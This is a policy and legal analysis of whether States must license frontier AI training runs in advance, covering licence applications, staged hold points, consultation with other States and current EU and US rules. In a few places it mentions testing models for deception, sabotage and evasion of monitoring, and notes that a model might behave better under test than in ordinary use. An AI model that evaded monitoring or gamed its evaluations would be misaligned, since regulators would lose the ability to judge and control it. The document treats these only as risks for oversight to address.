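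A regulator in doubt would therefore refuse authorization under Belfield's test but might still grant it under the BBNJ test. The stricter standard of care for ultrahazardous activities favours Belfield's test for the largest runs. But if a regulator had to be sure about the finished model before training began, it could hardly approve any frontier run.

### What an application would contain

Belfield would expect evidence of the model's likely capabilities and risks, details of information security, and plans for testing. The International Law Commission points to a fuller list in the Espoo Convention, a 1991 treaty on cross-border environmental assessment. Its nine items include alternatives to the project, the methods and assumptions behind any predictions, gaps in knowledge, and a summary for non-specialists. Adapted to AI training, an application might contain:

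- The planned compute in FLOP, divided between pre-training and post-training, with the dates and the location of the chips. The developer would also describe the training data and flag any that could teach dangerous skills, such as detailed virology or working code for attacking software.
- A forecast of what the model will be able to do, showing the smaller runs behind it and the range of error.
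- The containment plan, listing every tool and network the model can reach during training and testing. If it will have any internet access, the developer would explain why and who can cut it off.
- The security of the weights. Belfield mentions a scale from the research organization RAND with five levels, the highest of which is meant to withstand attacks by leading States. In 2024, Belfield wrote that no AI company had reached the third.
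- An evaluation plan that names the tests, the people who will run them and the points in training when they will do so.
- Conditions for stopping, written as results that someone can measure, and the name of the person with authority to stop the run.
- Emergency contacts at the developer, the data centre and the government, whom officials can reach at any hour.
- The alternatives the developer considered, such as a smaller run, a narrower set of data or a later start.

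Alternatives were a serious point of dispute in *Pulp Mills*, where Argentina complained that Uruguay had not considered other sites for the mill. The claim failed partly because the company had compared four. A developer that had considered removing virology papers from its training data could similarly show how much this would reduce the model's useful abilities and how much risk it would avoid.

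Large developers already produce some of this paperwork. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* (May 2026), for example, describes the company's safety practices for models that the EU's AI Act covers. The new burden would mainly be the forecast and the containment plan, because the developer would have to finish both before it knew what it had built.

### What developers can predict

Besides a run's compute, developers can estimate its cost and length fairly closely. They can also predict its pre-training loss by training a series of small models, fitting a curve to the results and extending it. A common form of the curve is:

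L = E + A × C^(−α)

Here L is the loss, C is the compute, and E is the part of the loss that more compute cannot remove. The developer estimates A and α from the small runs. If α is 0.05, doubling the compute multiplies the removable part of the loss by 2^(−0.05), or about 0.97, so the developer can expect that part to fall by about 3%. But the developer can't tell from this figure whether the model will learn to break into computers.

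Forecasts of particular skills are less reliable. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined published data on how models' scores change with scale and found a predictable trend in only 39% of cases. Reinforcement learning looked more predictable in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs* (2025). Khatri, Madaan and colleagues fitted curves to smaller amounts of training and successfully predicted the score of a run that took 100,000 chip-hours. But they were predicting performance on the kind of question the model was practising, and a regulator also needs to know about skills that nobody set out to teach.

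Dangerous skills are the hardest to forecast. *Frontier AI regulation* (2023), by Markus Anderljung and colleagues, warned that they can arise unexpectedly, and OpenAI's experience in 2026 suggests that they can be hard to measure even in a model that already exists. According to *Path to Astra*, OpenAI first judged that its model Astra might reach the company's "Critical" level of cybersecurity ability, and confirmed this only after gathering more evidence and running further tests. At that level, a model with the right tools can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

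OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards during the development of a Critical model, whether or not the company plans to release it. If the developer adds those safeguards only after confirming the ability, they will not cover the period when it emerged. A licence should therefore require them as soon as the forecast shows that the model could plausibly reach the Critical level. The regulator would sometimes demand precautions for a model that turned out to be weaker than expected, but that is usually a less serious mistake than leaving a stronger one badly contained.

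### Permission in stages

A State can deal with this uncertainty by granting permission one stage at a time. The first permission would let training start and continue to a fixed hold point, where work stops until the regulator allows it to continue. After the last hold point in training, the developer would need permission for its own staff to use the model and, later, for public release. Some early proposals left the first stage optional. AI Now Institute's *Why an Independent Agency and Why the FDA* quotes Anderljung and colleagues suggesting a licence to deploy a frontier model widely, and "potentially" to develop one. Article 6 would make the development licence compulsory.

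A staged licence satisfies the requirement of prior permission only if the regulator assesses each stage before it begins. The first assessment should cover the whole project, including the abilities the developer hopes the model will have at the end. Otherwise the developer could present a very dangerous run as a series of modest steps, and no official would consider whether the whole run was acceptable.

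Nuclear regulators have long divided permission into stages. In the traditional American process, a company needs one permit to build a reactor and a separate licence to operate it. Once the operator has loaded the fuel, engineers raise the power in steps and run tests at each one. The comparison with AI training is limited because physicists can predict a reactor's behaviour at the next power level far better than anyone can predict a model's behaviour after the next doubling of compute. A stopped training run also leaves behind a file of weights that someone could steal, so the training licence's security conditions have to continue during a pause.

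OpenAI has built a similar sequence for itself. Its *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment, with a review before each move. During research, the company keeps models in sealed test environments and runs frontier training without live internet access, while its strongest models keep probing the containment for weaknesses. A central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Internal deployment involves alignment tests and close monitoring, and the safeguards for external deployment must also address misuse by the public.

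A licence would need these same stages, but OpenAI decides for itself whether to move from one to the next. Under its Preparedness Framework, an internal advisory group makes recommendations that company leaders can accept or reject. A State could reach a different decision from the same evidence, particularly about a risk that falls mostly on people abroad.

At each stage the developer would ideally submit a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the next step is safe enough in the setting described. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* (September 2026) argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an aspiration and acknowledges that making them as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power would be hard, since each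 new level of ability brings new complexity. A regulator that insisted on the nuclear standard today would probably have to refuse every application. It could instead accept weaker evidence but grant a narrower permission, requiring more containment and setting the next hold point sooner.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer applies to train a model with 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, using the first 2 × 10²⁶ for pre-training and the rest for reinforcement learning. The developer has 100,000 of the chips from the earlier cost estimate. Together they perform 4 × 10¹⁹ useful FLOP per second, so the run takes about 87 days. At the same $2 per chip-hour, the compute costs about $417 million.

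The licence sets hold points at 0.75, 1.5 and 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP, each double the one before. Training reaches them on roughly days 22, 43 and 87, not counting the pauses. At the first two, the developer has to forecast only one doubling ahead, using results from the model itself instead of from much smaller models.

The licence also defines danger limits in advance. The limit for hacking could follow OpenAI's definition of "Critical". The limit for biology could be the ability to guide an untrained person through the hard steps of making a pathogen.

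| Hold point | What testers examine | Results match the forecast | Results are above the forecast or unclear | The model reaches a danger limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 × 10²⁶ | Loss and skills against the forecast; hacking and biology tests on a fine-tuned copy; security of the weights | Training continues to 1.5 × 10²⁶ | The developer revises its forecast, and the regulator adds a hold point at about 1.1 × 10²⁶ | Training stops until a new assessment supports stricter conditions |
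| 1.5 × 10²⁶ | The same skills in more depth, with outside testers; attempts to break out of the planned reinforcement learning environments; a drill of the emergency stop | Pre-training finishes and reinforcement learning begins | Pre-training may finish, but reinforcement learning waits for further tests | Training stops, and the developer locks away the weights while the State decides whether the project can continue |
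| 3 × 10²⁶ | Long tasks without supervision; deception, sabotage and attempts to evade monitoring; all the earlier tests on the finished model | Staff may use the model under monitoring, and the developer may apply to release it | Testing continues in containment, without ordinary staff use | The model stays in containment unless a new safety case persuades the regulator to allow a limited use |

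At the first hold point, testers would copy the raw model, fine-tune the copy briefly to carry out tasks, and give it the tools an attacker would use. The raw model does not yet follow instructions reliably, so testing it without these changes would understate what it could do after post-training. The copy needs the same containment as the original.

Now suppose the developer predicted that this copy would solve 20% of a set of difficult hacking tasks, and it solves 45%. The copy is still below the limit, but the forecast was wrong about the skill that matters most. The developer fits a new curve, which shows that the model could reach the limit before 1.5 × 10²⁶ FLOP. The regulator therefore adds a hold point and requires the stronger containment now, before the extra ability appears.

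The second hold point is especially important because it is the last one before reinforcement learning, when the model starts to attempt tasks and may use tools. A licence based only on FLOP might not account for that change. If the developer starts reinforcement learning earlier than planned, the hold point should also move earlier.

By the third hold point the developer has used its whole compute budget, and officials will be under heavy pressure to approve the model. Writing the danger limits into the licence before training makes it harder for either side to argue for a looser standard later. The licence should also bar staff from using saved copies for ordinary work between hold points, because each copy is already a working model.

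### Would an "FDA for AI" work?

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides whether companies may sell new medicines, and people who want to license AI often cite it as a model. Carpenter and Ezell (2024), in *An FDA for AI?*, call this approval regulation, in which the regulator makes a company test its product and uses the results to decide whether the company may take the next step. The company has to test more than it otherwise would, and it has a reason to keep the regulator's trust because it will need approval for its next product. Staged licensing applies the same method to training.

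Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI yet meets the conditions that make approval work for medicines. A drug is an identifiable molecule, and regulators can see that a company is running a trial. Doctors know many of the harms to look for, such as liver damage, and large trials show how often they occur. AI testers have no comparable list of warning signs for catastrophe. They tend to study dangers people have already imagined. Banking regulators did the same before 2008, and their stress tests did not include a severe enough fall in house prices. A model might also behave better during a test than in ordinary use.

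Hold points provide more evidence about each model, but a model may still pose a danger that nobody thought to test for. The containment conditions therefore have to apply even when every test result is good.

Carpenter and Ezell leave open the possibility of approval. American drug regulation began in 1906 with powers to inspect medicines and remove them from the market. Review before sale came in the 1930s, and a requirement to prove effectiveness followed in 1962. Lighter AI rules could similarly teach regulators what to measure, although Carpenter and Ezell admit that the worst harm might happen while regulators were still learning. Under Article 6, a State cannot wait decades before requiring permission, but it can begin with crude tests and improve them.

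Critics of pre-approval worry first about delay. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that holding back a frontier model could do more damage than holding back a medical treatment, because it could slow progress across the whole economy. Belfield replies that companies already plan and check these runs carefully, so sharing a risk assessment would add little work. That is plausible for the paperwork, but less so for pauses during training. In the worked example, idle chips would cost $4.8 million a day, so two five-day pauses would add $48 million, or about 12% of the compute bill. The developer could reduce this cost by using the chips for other work. That price seems reasonable for a run that might cause a disaster abroad, but waiting up to six months for other States to respond could cost far more than the tests.

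Weak expertise may be the more serious objection. By Carpenter and Ezell's count, American agencies employ more than 60,000 bank examiners, and nothing similar exists for frontier AI. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that regulators can develop expertise through having the power to refuse approval. According to Amy Kapczynski, an adviser to the project, people knew little about how drugs worked until an agency gave companies a reason to find out. This is a good reason to expect regulators to improve, but it doesn't help the official who has to decide on the first application.

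That official could rely on outside experts. In November 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced that four outside groups, Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, would work inside the company, with rules on conflicts of interest and publication. The Commission lets a State rely on a non-governmental authority to evaluate an assessment, so groups like these could do much of the technical work. They would need to answer to the regulator as well as to the developer that gives them access. The BBNJ Agreement offers smaller countries another precedent, a shared roster of experts whom States with limited capacity can ask for help.

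Licensing could also protect the companies it is supposed to control from competition. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* points out that large firms can pay for lawyers and withstand delays in a way that start-ups, universities and open-source developers cannot. This objection is weak at the scale of the worked example, since anyone who can spend $417 million on compute can pay for an application. It is stronger near 10²⁵ FLOP, the threshold that Sacks criticized on similar grounds. Short forms, quick screening and public money for testing would help there.

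The Cato Institute adds that officials could use a licensing power to punish companies they dislike, especially when the product can create political speech. It considers FDA-style approval deeply flawed, but it argued in 2026 that the White House's informal pressure on AI developers was in some ways worse, because nobody knew the standard for release or how to challenge a decision. Under a formal process, officials would have to base decisions on technical grounds and publish their reasons, and companies could appeal. These protections would not remove political influence, but a developer that lost a licence could show a court which test it had passed.

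## How would other States be consulted before permission is given?

If the risk assessment shows that a training run could do significant harm abroad, Article 8 requires the State of origin to notify the States likely to be affected and send them the assessment and the technical information behind it. The State of origin may not decide on the licence until they respond, for which they have at most six months. The International Law Commission links the duty to notify to *Corfu Channel*, in which the International Court of Justice based the duty to warn on "elementary considerations of humanity".

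The State of origin must send the other States its analysis as well as the raw data, and must pass on relevant data that it obtains later. It doesn't have to commission new research for them.

The six-month limit applies to the replies, not to any talks that follow. Under Article 9, any of the States concerned can ask for consultations on preventive measures, and the States agree at the start how long the talks should last. The Commission says consultations may take place before authorization or while the activity is under way, so a government could arguably grant the licence once the replies are in and continue the talks afterwards. But Article 9 also describes what a State must do after failed talks "in case it decides to authorize" the activity, which suggests the decision normally comes after the talks. A careful government would therefore allow time for both the replies and the talks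 before deciding.

The talks must be genuine. The Commission takes its test from the *North Sea Continental Shelf* cases of 1969, in which the International Court of Justice said that negotiations are not meaningful when one side insists on its own position without considering any change. An official who presented a finished AI licence and refused to discuss its containment conditions would fail that test, even if the conditions were good. The other States have no veto, partly because one of them might drag out the talks in bad faith. If the talks fail, the State of origin may authorize the run after taking the other States' interests into account.

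Article 10 lists factors for the States to weigh. One is the standard the objecting State applies to similar activities at home, so a government that lets its own companies train comparable models without containment would struggle to demand strict containment abroad. Another is willingness to share the cost. In the earlier worked example, a State that wanted an extra five-day pause for testing could offer to pay part of the $24 million cost of leaving the chips idle.

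A State that receives no notice can request it under Article 11 if it has reasonable grounds to believe that the activity threatens it. The request must document those grounds. During the consultations that follow, the State can ask the State of origin to reduce the risk and, where appropriate, to suspend the activity for a reasonable period. A developer whose government did not notify other States might therefore have to stop partway through a training run.

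An AI risk may affect every State, so up to 192 other members of the United Nations could be entitled to notice. One slow reply could extend the wait to the full six months. The State of origin may choose how to send the notices and could use an international organization. That would deliver the notices faster but would not speed up the replies, especially since each government should inform its own people at risk before it answers.

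### What six months would do to a training run

At the end of November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company had moved the pre-training of its next model from November to January, mainly to improve weight security and alignment. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes him calling a six-week delay "very substantial" when leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. *Anthropic has delayed its next Claude model by at least six weeks* (Gangwar, 2026) reports that the company will also wait 14 days before using a new model to improve later ones. The full wait under Article 8 is more than four times as long as the six-week delay.

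Suppose another developer wants to start pre-training on 11 January 2027, and its government sends out the assessment on 1 December 2026. How much a delay matters depends partly on the length of the run. The run in the earlier example took 87 days, but Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI trends, finds that frontier training times have grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020. It expects them to reach a limit of about nine months around 2027, with a range of 2025 to 2029.

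The limit exists because a developer that starts later can use better algorithms and chips. Epoch AI estimates that better algorithms multiply what a given amount of computing achieves by about 3 a year, and that hardware gives 1.35 times as much computing per dollar each year. For a run that has to finish on a fixed date, the best length is then:

1 / ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 0.71 years, or about 8.6 months

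A developer planning a longer run would get a better model by the same date if it started later. The table gives dates for both run lengths and excludes pauses at hold points.

| How the State consults | Training starts | An 87-day run ends | A nine-month run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| No consultation | 11 January 2027 | 8 April 2027 | 11 October 2027 |
| Last reply arrives after six months | 1 June 2027 | 27 August 2027 | 1 March 2028 |
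| Six months for replies, then 60 days of talks | 31 July 2027 | 26 October 2027 | 30 April 2028 |

If consultation takes the full six months, training starts 141 days late. If the developer in the worked example left its chips idle for all that time, it would lose about $677 million, more than the $417 million of computing the run needs. In practice it would use the chips for other models or for customers, so the main effect would be a delay to the model.

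The assessment would also go out of date. At Epoch AI's rates, a dollar of computing achieves about twice as much after six months, since √(3 × 1.35) ≈ 2. The developer could keep to the plan it had described and train with old methods, or redesign the run and make the assessment inaccurate. Meanwhile, the rest of the field would advance. Globaia reproduces figures from the evaluator METR, as of April 2026, in which the length of software task that AI agents can complete with a 50% success rate doubles every 129 days, or grows about 2.7-fold during a six-month wait. According to Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, open-weight models in October 2026 were six to seven months behind closed ones in hacking ability. By the time the last State replied, anyone might be able to download a model nearly as good at hacking as the best closed model was when the notice went out.

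The developer could avoid the delay by applying earlier. For training to start on 11 January after a full six months, the developer's government would have had to send the notices by 11 July 2026. But an assessment finished by then could hardly have taken account of the Hugging Face break-in that month. The government's duty to pass on later data would help, although Article 8 doesn't say whether important new data gives the other States more time.

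Separate notices for every run would also create a queue. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, reports that about two new models a month exceeded 10²⁵ FLOP in 2024, and that more than 30 had done so by June 2025. If each had needed a six-month wait, a foreign ministry would have had about twelve open files at any time, too many for a small country to study properly.

According to Amodei, American models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so if the American government waited six months and China did not, the United States could lose much of its lead. Articles 8 and 9 make no exception for competition between States. This is a good reason for the leading AI States to agree on a faster procedure that applies to all of them.

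### One notice for several runs

Because the Prevention Articles do not define "activity", a State could treat a developer's planned runs for the coming year as one programme and notify other States once. The notice would describe the largest planned run, the kinds of training, the containment measures, the hold points and the danger limits. After the replies and any talks, the State could authorize the programme and let each run start once its regulator had confirmed that the run fell within the description in the notice.

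The description sent to other States has to be specific enough for a foreign official to judge the danger. If it said only that a company would train advanced models safely, those States would have nothing to assess, and the State of origin would not have met its duty under Article 8. The approval should also expire. At the rate METR has measured, the length of the tasks agents can handle grows about sevenfold in a year, so a year is probably near the limit of how far ahead anyone can credibly forecast.

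One notice should also cover every stage of a single run. If each of the three hold points in the worked example needed its own six-month wait, consultation would add 18 months to 87 days of training. The notice should explain what the regulator will do at each hold point. Article 12 requires a timely exchange of information while the activity is under way, so the State can send the test results to the other governments as they arrive.

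States could combine a programme notice with standing consultation, in which named officials from each country meet regularly and already know the developer's plans. Six months is the maximum time for a response, so States could agree to comment on individual runs within 30 days. The International Law Commission encourages States to agree on special regimes for hazardous activities.

In the example, the State would have sent the programme notice on 1 June 2026 and had the last reply by 1 December. It would send details of the January run on 1 December, receive comments by 31 December and let training begin on 11 January as planned. A country that stayed out of the standing consultation would still have had six months to comment on the programme. The weak point is that a serious objection to the whole programme could still take months to resolve in talks under Article 9.

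### What the State of origin may keep secret

An AI licence application contains information that rivals and thieves would want. Article 14 lets the State of origin withhold information "vital to" its national security or to the protection of industrial secrets, as well as information "concerning intellectual property". The wording on intellectual property is so broad that a developer could apply it to almost everything it produces. But the Commission calls the exception narrow, and the State must still cooperate in good faith and provide as much information as it can. The Commission says this should include, for example, a general description of the risk and the type and extent of the possible harm.

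For an AI run, the State could divide the application like this:

| Part of the application | What every notified State could receive | What the State of origin could withhold |
|---|---|---|
| Size and schedule | The dates and an approximate range of compute | The exact FLOP and the training methods |
| Forecast | The expected level of each dangerous skill, with the range of error | The smaller runs and fitted curves behind it |
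| Training data | Any categories that could teach dangerous skills | The sources and the exact mixture |
| Containment | The networks and tools the model can reach, and who can cut them off | Technical details that would help someone defeat the containment |
| Security of the weights | The standard the developer meets and who checked it | The layout of the defences and their known weaknesses |
| Tests and stopping conditions | The danger limits, the hold points and a summary of results | Test material that would help someone make a pathogen or attack a network |
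| Emergency contacts | Everything | Nothing |

The State of origin should give other States a precise forecast of what the model may be able to do, since that is mainly what they need to know, but an approximate compute figure rather than an exact one. Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) point out in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that a regulator could estimate how efficient a developer's algorithms are from the compute and the model's test scores. A rival government could make the same calculation.

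Some governments will not trust a summary of the application. Trager and colleagues describe how the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites, made States more willing to share intelligence with it by limiting access to a few staff, having them sign confidentiality agreements and accepting private briefings for its director general. Similarly, a small group of cleared experts could read the full application and tell the other governments whether the summary was fair.

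### Certifying the regulator

Trager and colleagues propose an International AI Organization that would certify each State's system of regulation, not individual companies or projects. To be certified, a State would have to adopt the international standards and show that it could enforce them. In one version, the State would license frontier models above a threshold such as 10²⁴ FLOP, the companies that train them, and data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. Developers would send their plans to their own regulator before training.

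The proposal is modeled on civil aviation. The International Civil Aviation Organization audits how well governments oversee their airlines. If the United States finds that a country does not meet international standards, it can bar that country's airlines. For AI, certified States would refuse imports of products that relied on AI from uncertified countries, and could also refuse to sell those countries advanced chips.

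Certification would remove the wait before each run, because other States would be consulted when the organization set the standards and audited the regulator. Avoiding that wait matters more at a threshold of 10²⁴ FLOP, which would cover far more runs than 10²⁵. Certification would also keep most technical secrets within the licensing State. A government that licensed carelessly could lose access to foreign markets, whereas one that ignores objections under Article 9 faces no automatic penalty.

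In exchange, other States would give up the notice and assessment that Article 8 guarantees them. A well-run regulator can still approve a dangerous project, and neighbouring States might first hear of it when something went wrong. Certified States could agree among themselves to accept this, but their agreement would not remove the rights of States outside it. A better version would require certified regulators to send a short notice of each covered run and allow 30 days for comments.

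Small countries might also lose influence. Article 8 gives every State likely to suffer harm the same right to notice, but Trager and colleagues suggest that the organization's board might reserve seats for the States with the most advanced AI industries, partly because those States might not join otherwise.

### Joint review by safety institutes

Several governments have set up AI safety institutes, public bodies that test advanced models. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a conditional AI safety treaty that would give a network of these institutes authority over frontier development. The institutes would set a compute threshold. For models above it, the institutes or other public bodies would run tests at intervals during development, and accredited auditors would check the developer's security and management. If the institutes found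 a model's risk unacceptable, the States party to the treaty would have to ensure that its development paused.

Tests during development would give other States much better evidence than a file sent before training, because their experts would see results from the model itself. The reviews could take place at the hold points, where work stops anyway, so they might add days instead of months. But because the treaty schedules the tests during development, it does not clearly give other States a say before training starts. To match Article 8, the network would also have to receive the plan and the risk assessment before then.

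Secrecy would limit cooperation between the institutes. The most revealing tests require access to a model's inner workings, and an institute may get that access only for models developed in its own country. Scholefield and colleagues therefore expect the institutes to accept one another's results. This would require considerable trust between the United States and China, and the treaty would need both countries to work. China had no official national institute when they wrote, although five Chinese organizations together did similar work. Countries with no institute would depend on a regional one.

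The proposal also leaves open how many institutes must agree that a risk is unacceptable. If one were enough, every institute would have the veto that the Commission refused to give affected States, and a government could use it to delay a competitor's model. If the treaty required a majority, the other institutes could outvote the one whose country faced the greatest danger. The treaty could instead let any institute call a short pause for more tests and require a majority for anything longer.

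## Would notification or voluntary review count as authorization?

Authorization under Article 6 means permission, so a developer that only tells the government about a training run, or lets officials examine the finished model, has not been authorized. As of December 2026, none of the European Union, California, New York or the US federal government requires developers to get permission before they start training a frontier model.

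### A test from the commentary

Since the International Law Commission's definition requires a governmental authority, a private auditor's certificate is not enough.

Permission also means little if the authority cannot refuse it. In its June 2001 draft, the Commission assumed that a State which denies authorization will stop the activity. Article 9 also implies a power to refuse, since it leaves the State of origin free to decide against a project after consulting other States.

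Because authorization must be "prior", a developer that has heard nothing from the government may not begin. This is true under both the Commission's 1994 draft, which obliged States to ensure that covered activities "are not carried out" without authorization, and the final text, which obliges States to "require" it.

A form of control counts as authorization under Article 6 if national law forbids the training run until a public authority permits it and the authority can refuse because of the risk. A State that granted licences without assessing the risk would have an authorization system but would still breach Article 7.

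### Which forms of control pass

An individual licence passes, provided the developer needs it before training.

A general permit approves a whole class of activities in advance, and anyone who meets its conditions may start without a separate decision. This can count as authorization, because a public authority has considered the class and set the terms. But governments normally use general permits for minor risks. Under the US Clean Water Act, for example, the Army Corps of Engineers issues them for categories of work in wetlands that have only minimal environmental effects. General permits are poorly suited to frontier training, because the runs differ from one another and their risk is the reason for requiring a licence. The yearly programme approval described earlier is closer to an individual licence, because the State assesses one developer's described plans.

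Some systems require the developer to notify the State and then wait while it decides whether to object. In the United States, for example, the sponsor of a clinical trial of a new drug files an application with the FDA and may begin 30 days later unless the agency imposes a hold. Such a system probably counts as authorization if officials must review every file and can forbid the training run, since the Commission leaves the form of permission to each State. It would not count in practice if officials who raised no objection had usually not opened the file. The waiting period must also pause while other States prepare their replies, which can take six months. Otherwise the run would become lawful by default before the State of origin was allowed to decide.

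Notification alone would not count as authorization, though it does help the State find out which training runs are under way. The developer can start training as soon as it has sent the form.

Registration usually does not count as authorization, for the same reason. Even if a law forbids unregistered companies to operate, a company can comply just by filing. Registration would count only if the registrar could refuse a company because what it planned to train was dangerous.

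Voluntary review does not count as authorization if a developer may decline it and train anyway, because the State has not required anything. This is true even if the review is excellent and officials learn more from it than they would from a licence application.

### The European Union's duty to notify

Article 52 of the EU's AI Act comes closest to requiring notification before training. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its model meeting the compute threshold for systemic risk, or of learning that it will. According to the preamble, developers can know before a training run ends that the model will meet the threshold, because they allocate computing power in advance.

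The knowledge trigger matters because a large run crosses the threshold so quickly. The 100,000 chips in the earlier example would pass 10²⁵ FLOP in just under three days. If the developer could wait until then and take two more weeks, its notice would arrive on day 17, after about 5.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Because the developer knew the planned size from the start, it should notify much sooner, perhaps before training begins.

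A developer that notifies the European Commission under Article 52 of the EU AI Act does not have to wait for an answer. The Commission can reject the developer's argument that its model poses no systemic risk despite its size, but this only denies the developer an exemption from extra duties, and training can continue. The Commission's stronger powers, such as requiring a developer to restrict or withdraw a model, concern the model's availability on the market. Adding a waiting period and a power to object would make Article 52 similar to the FDA's system for clinical trials.

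It is less clear how far the AI Act covers models that a company never sells. Andrš (2026), in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, warns companies not to assume that in-house models are out of scope. She raises the question because, according to OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in, an internal research model had the broadest confirmed role.

The Act excludes research and development before a model goes on the market. Its preamble also exempts purely internal uses, but only if they are not essential to a product or service for others and do not affect people's rights. A lab that uses an unreleased model to write the code for its commercial systems might struggle to meet that condition. Even so, a wider scope would bring more models under duties to notify, assess and report, none of which requires developers to obtain permission.

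Notifying Brussels of a training run in Texas would also not discharge the duty of the United States, which is the State of origin.

### California and New York

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, relies mainly on public disclosure. A large frontier developer must publish a framework explaining how it manages catastrophic risk, and a report on each new frontier model by the time it releases the model. It must also report serious safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services and regularly send that office summaries of its assessments of catastrophic risk from using its models internally.

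The summaries give officials some information about models before the public sees them, but no official approves the framework, the report or the run. A developer that publishes a candid account of a frightening model has complied with this part of the law, and the state has no power to grant or refuse permission based on that account. The shutdown power that the November review recommended would let the state stop a dangerous run but would not require developers to get permission before starting one.

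New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also relies on disclosure and incident reports. It requires large developers to register with a new office in the state's financial regulator. The office will then know whom to supervise, but developers will not have to submit each training run for a decision. The regulator already licenses banks and insurers, so its staff have experience refusing applicants, and the legislature could one day give the AI office the same power.

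A licence from a US state could in principle satisfy Article 6. International law treats the organs of a state or province as organs of the country, so California's permission would count as permission from the United States. It would cover only the training runs California had power to regulate, and the federal government would remain responsible for the rest.

### The White House review framework

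The US federal government chose voluntary review. Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), directs officials to design a framework under which developers can give the government access to a "covered frontier model" for up to 30 days before releasing it to other "trusted partners", such as operators of critical infrastructure. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models are covered, using a classified test of their hacking ability. Under section 3(c), nothing in section 3 may be read as authorizing a mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for developing or releasing models.

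Officials finalized the framework in August and were still keeping it secret in mid-October, according to *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026). Axios' *Scoop* (2026) describes its contents, based on accounts from people briefed on them. The framework covers closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define either, and it excludes open models. During the 30-day review, the developer would keep the model in a high-security environment, log who uses it and limit its own employees' access.

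Those limits on staff most resemble a licence condition because they control internal use, but they start after training has finished. Officials also reportedly encouraged companies to submit models as close to public release as possible instead of early versions. This makes sense for a government worried about what customers will receive, but it moves the review even further from the point at which Article 6 requires authorization.

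Critics think the framework is not voluntary in practice. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls it a "de facto involuntary licensing/preapproval regime". From the other side of American politics, the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* sets out the evidence. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to force two Anthropic models out of public access. On 26 June, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, although it had planned an open launch. The administration gave it the "green light" for a broad launch in July.

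In *‘Voluntary’ Until the Government Is Your Customer*, Tillipman (2026) describes how government purchasing can indirectly pressure developers to participate. The large developers all want to sell to the federal government, which can ask about participation when it scores bids or make it a condition of a contract. Contractors can pass that demand on to the companies that supply their models. Tillipman gives the example of FedRAMP, a security programme for cloud services that began as guidance, became a practical requirement for selling to agencies and was later written into statute. The NSA director can also designate a model whether or not its developer asks.

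Others read the order more literally. CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* reads it as evidence that the administration, after briefly considering a licensing regime, had little interest in regulating the industry. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) also finds that the order stops short of licensing, and warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, the criteria are too narrow or the review is too short.

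The critics' account of what happened to GPT-5.6 is more convincing, because the company had just seen the government pull a competitor's product and was not entirely free to refuse. The lack of a document called a licence would not by itself prevent the process from counting as authorization.

The system would still fail the test. OpenAI's permission, if that is the right word, was to launch a model it had already trained. Nothing obliged the company to ask before training, and Section 3(c) states that it creates no such obligation. Pressure through contracts has little effect on a developer that does not want federal business, and the framework excludes open models, however dangerous their training. There is also no public standard for refusing permission. According to the legal journal Just Security, the order does not expressly state what the 30 days of access are for.

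The order could be adapted into an authorization scheme. Developers may already ask whether a model "under development" will count as covered, which gives the government a way to learn about training in progress. A statute would have to make that inquiry compulsory before a training run and give an official the power to refuse permission.

### Two bills that go further

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act (H.R. 10538) in September 2026. Their summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a permanent ban on AI that matches or exceeds human abilities across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. Other advanced AI development would pause until a new federal agency had working rules and "model review processes". Individuals who broke the bans could face up to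 20 years in prison.

The bill's pause would go further than Article 6 requires. Article 6 lets a State authorize dangerous work after assessing it, but no covered run could lawfully start during the pause, so the State would have none to authorize.

Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, reports that the bill would require federal approval before companies could deploy advanced systems. That approval would come too late to authorize training. The sponsors also want the review processes to ensure safe development, and the agency would monitor frontier systems throughout their life, but monitoring a training run does not authorize it. The bill would satisfy Article 6 only if the agency's rules also barred developers from starting a covered run without its approval.

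Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. If that is right, the bill would prohibit some models outright, and they would never reach the approval process. Cappelletti considers the bill unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress.

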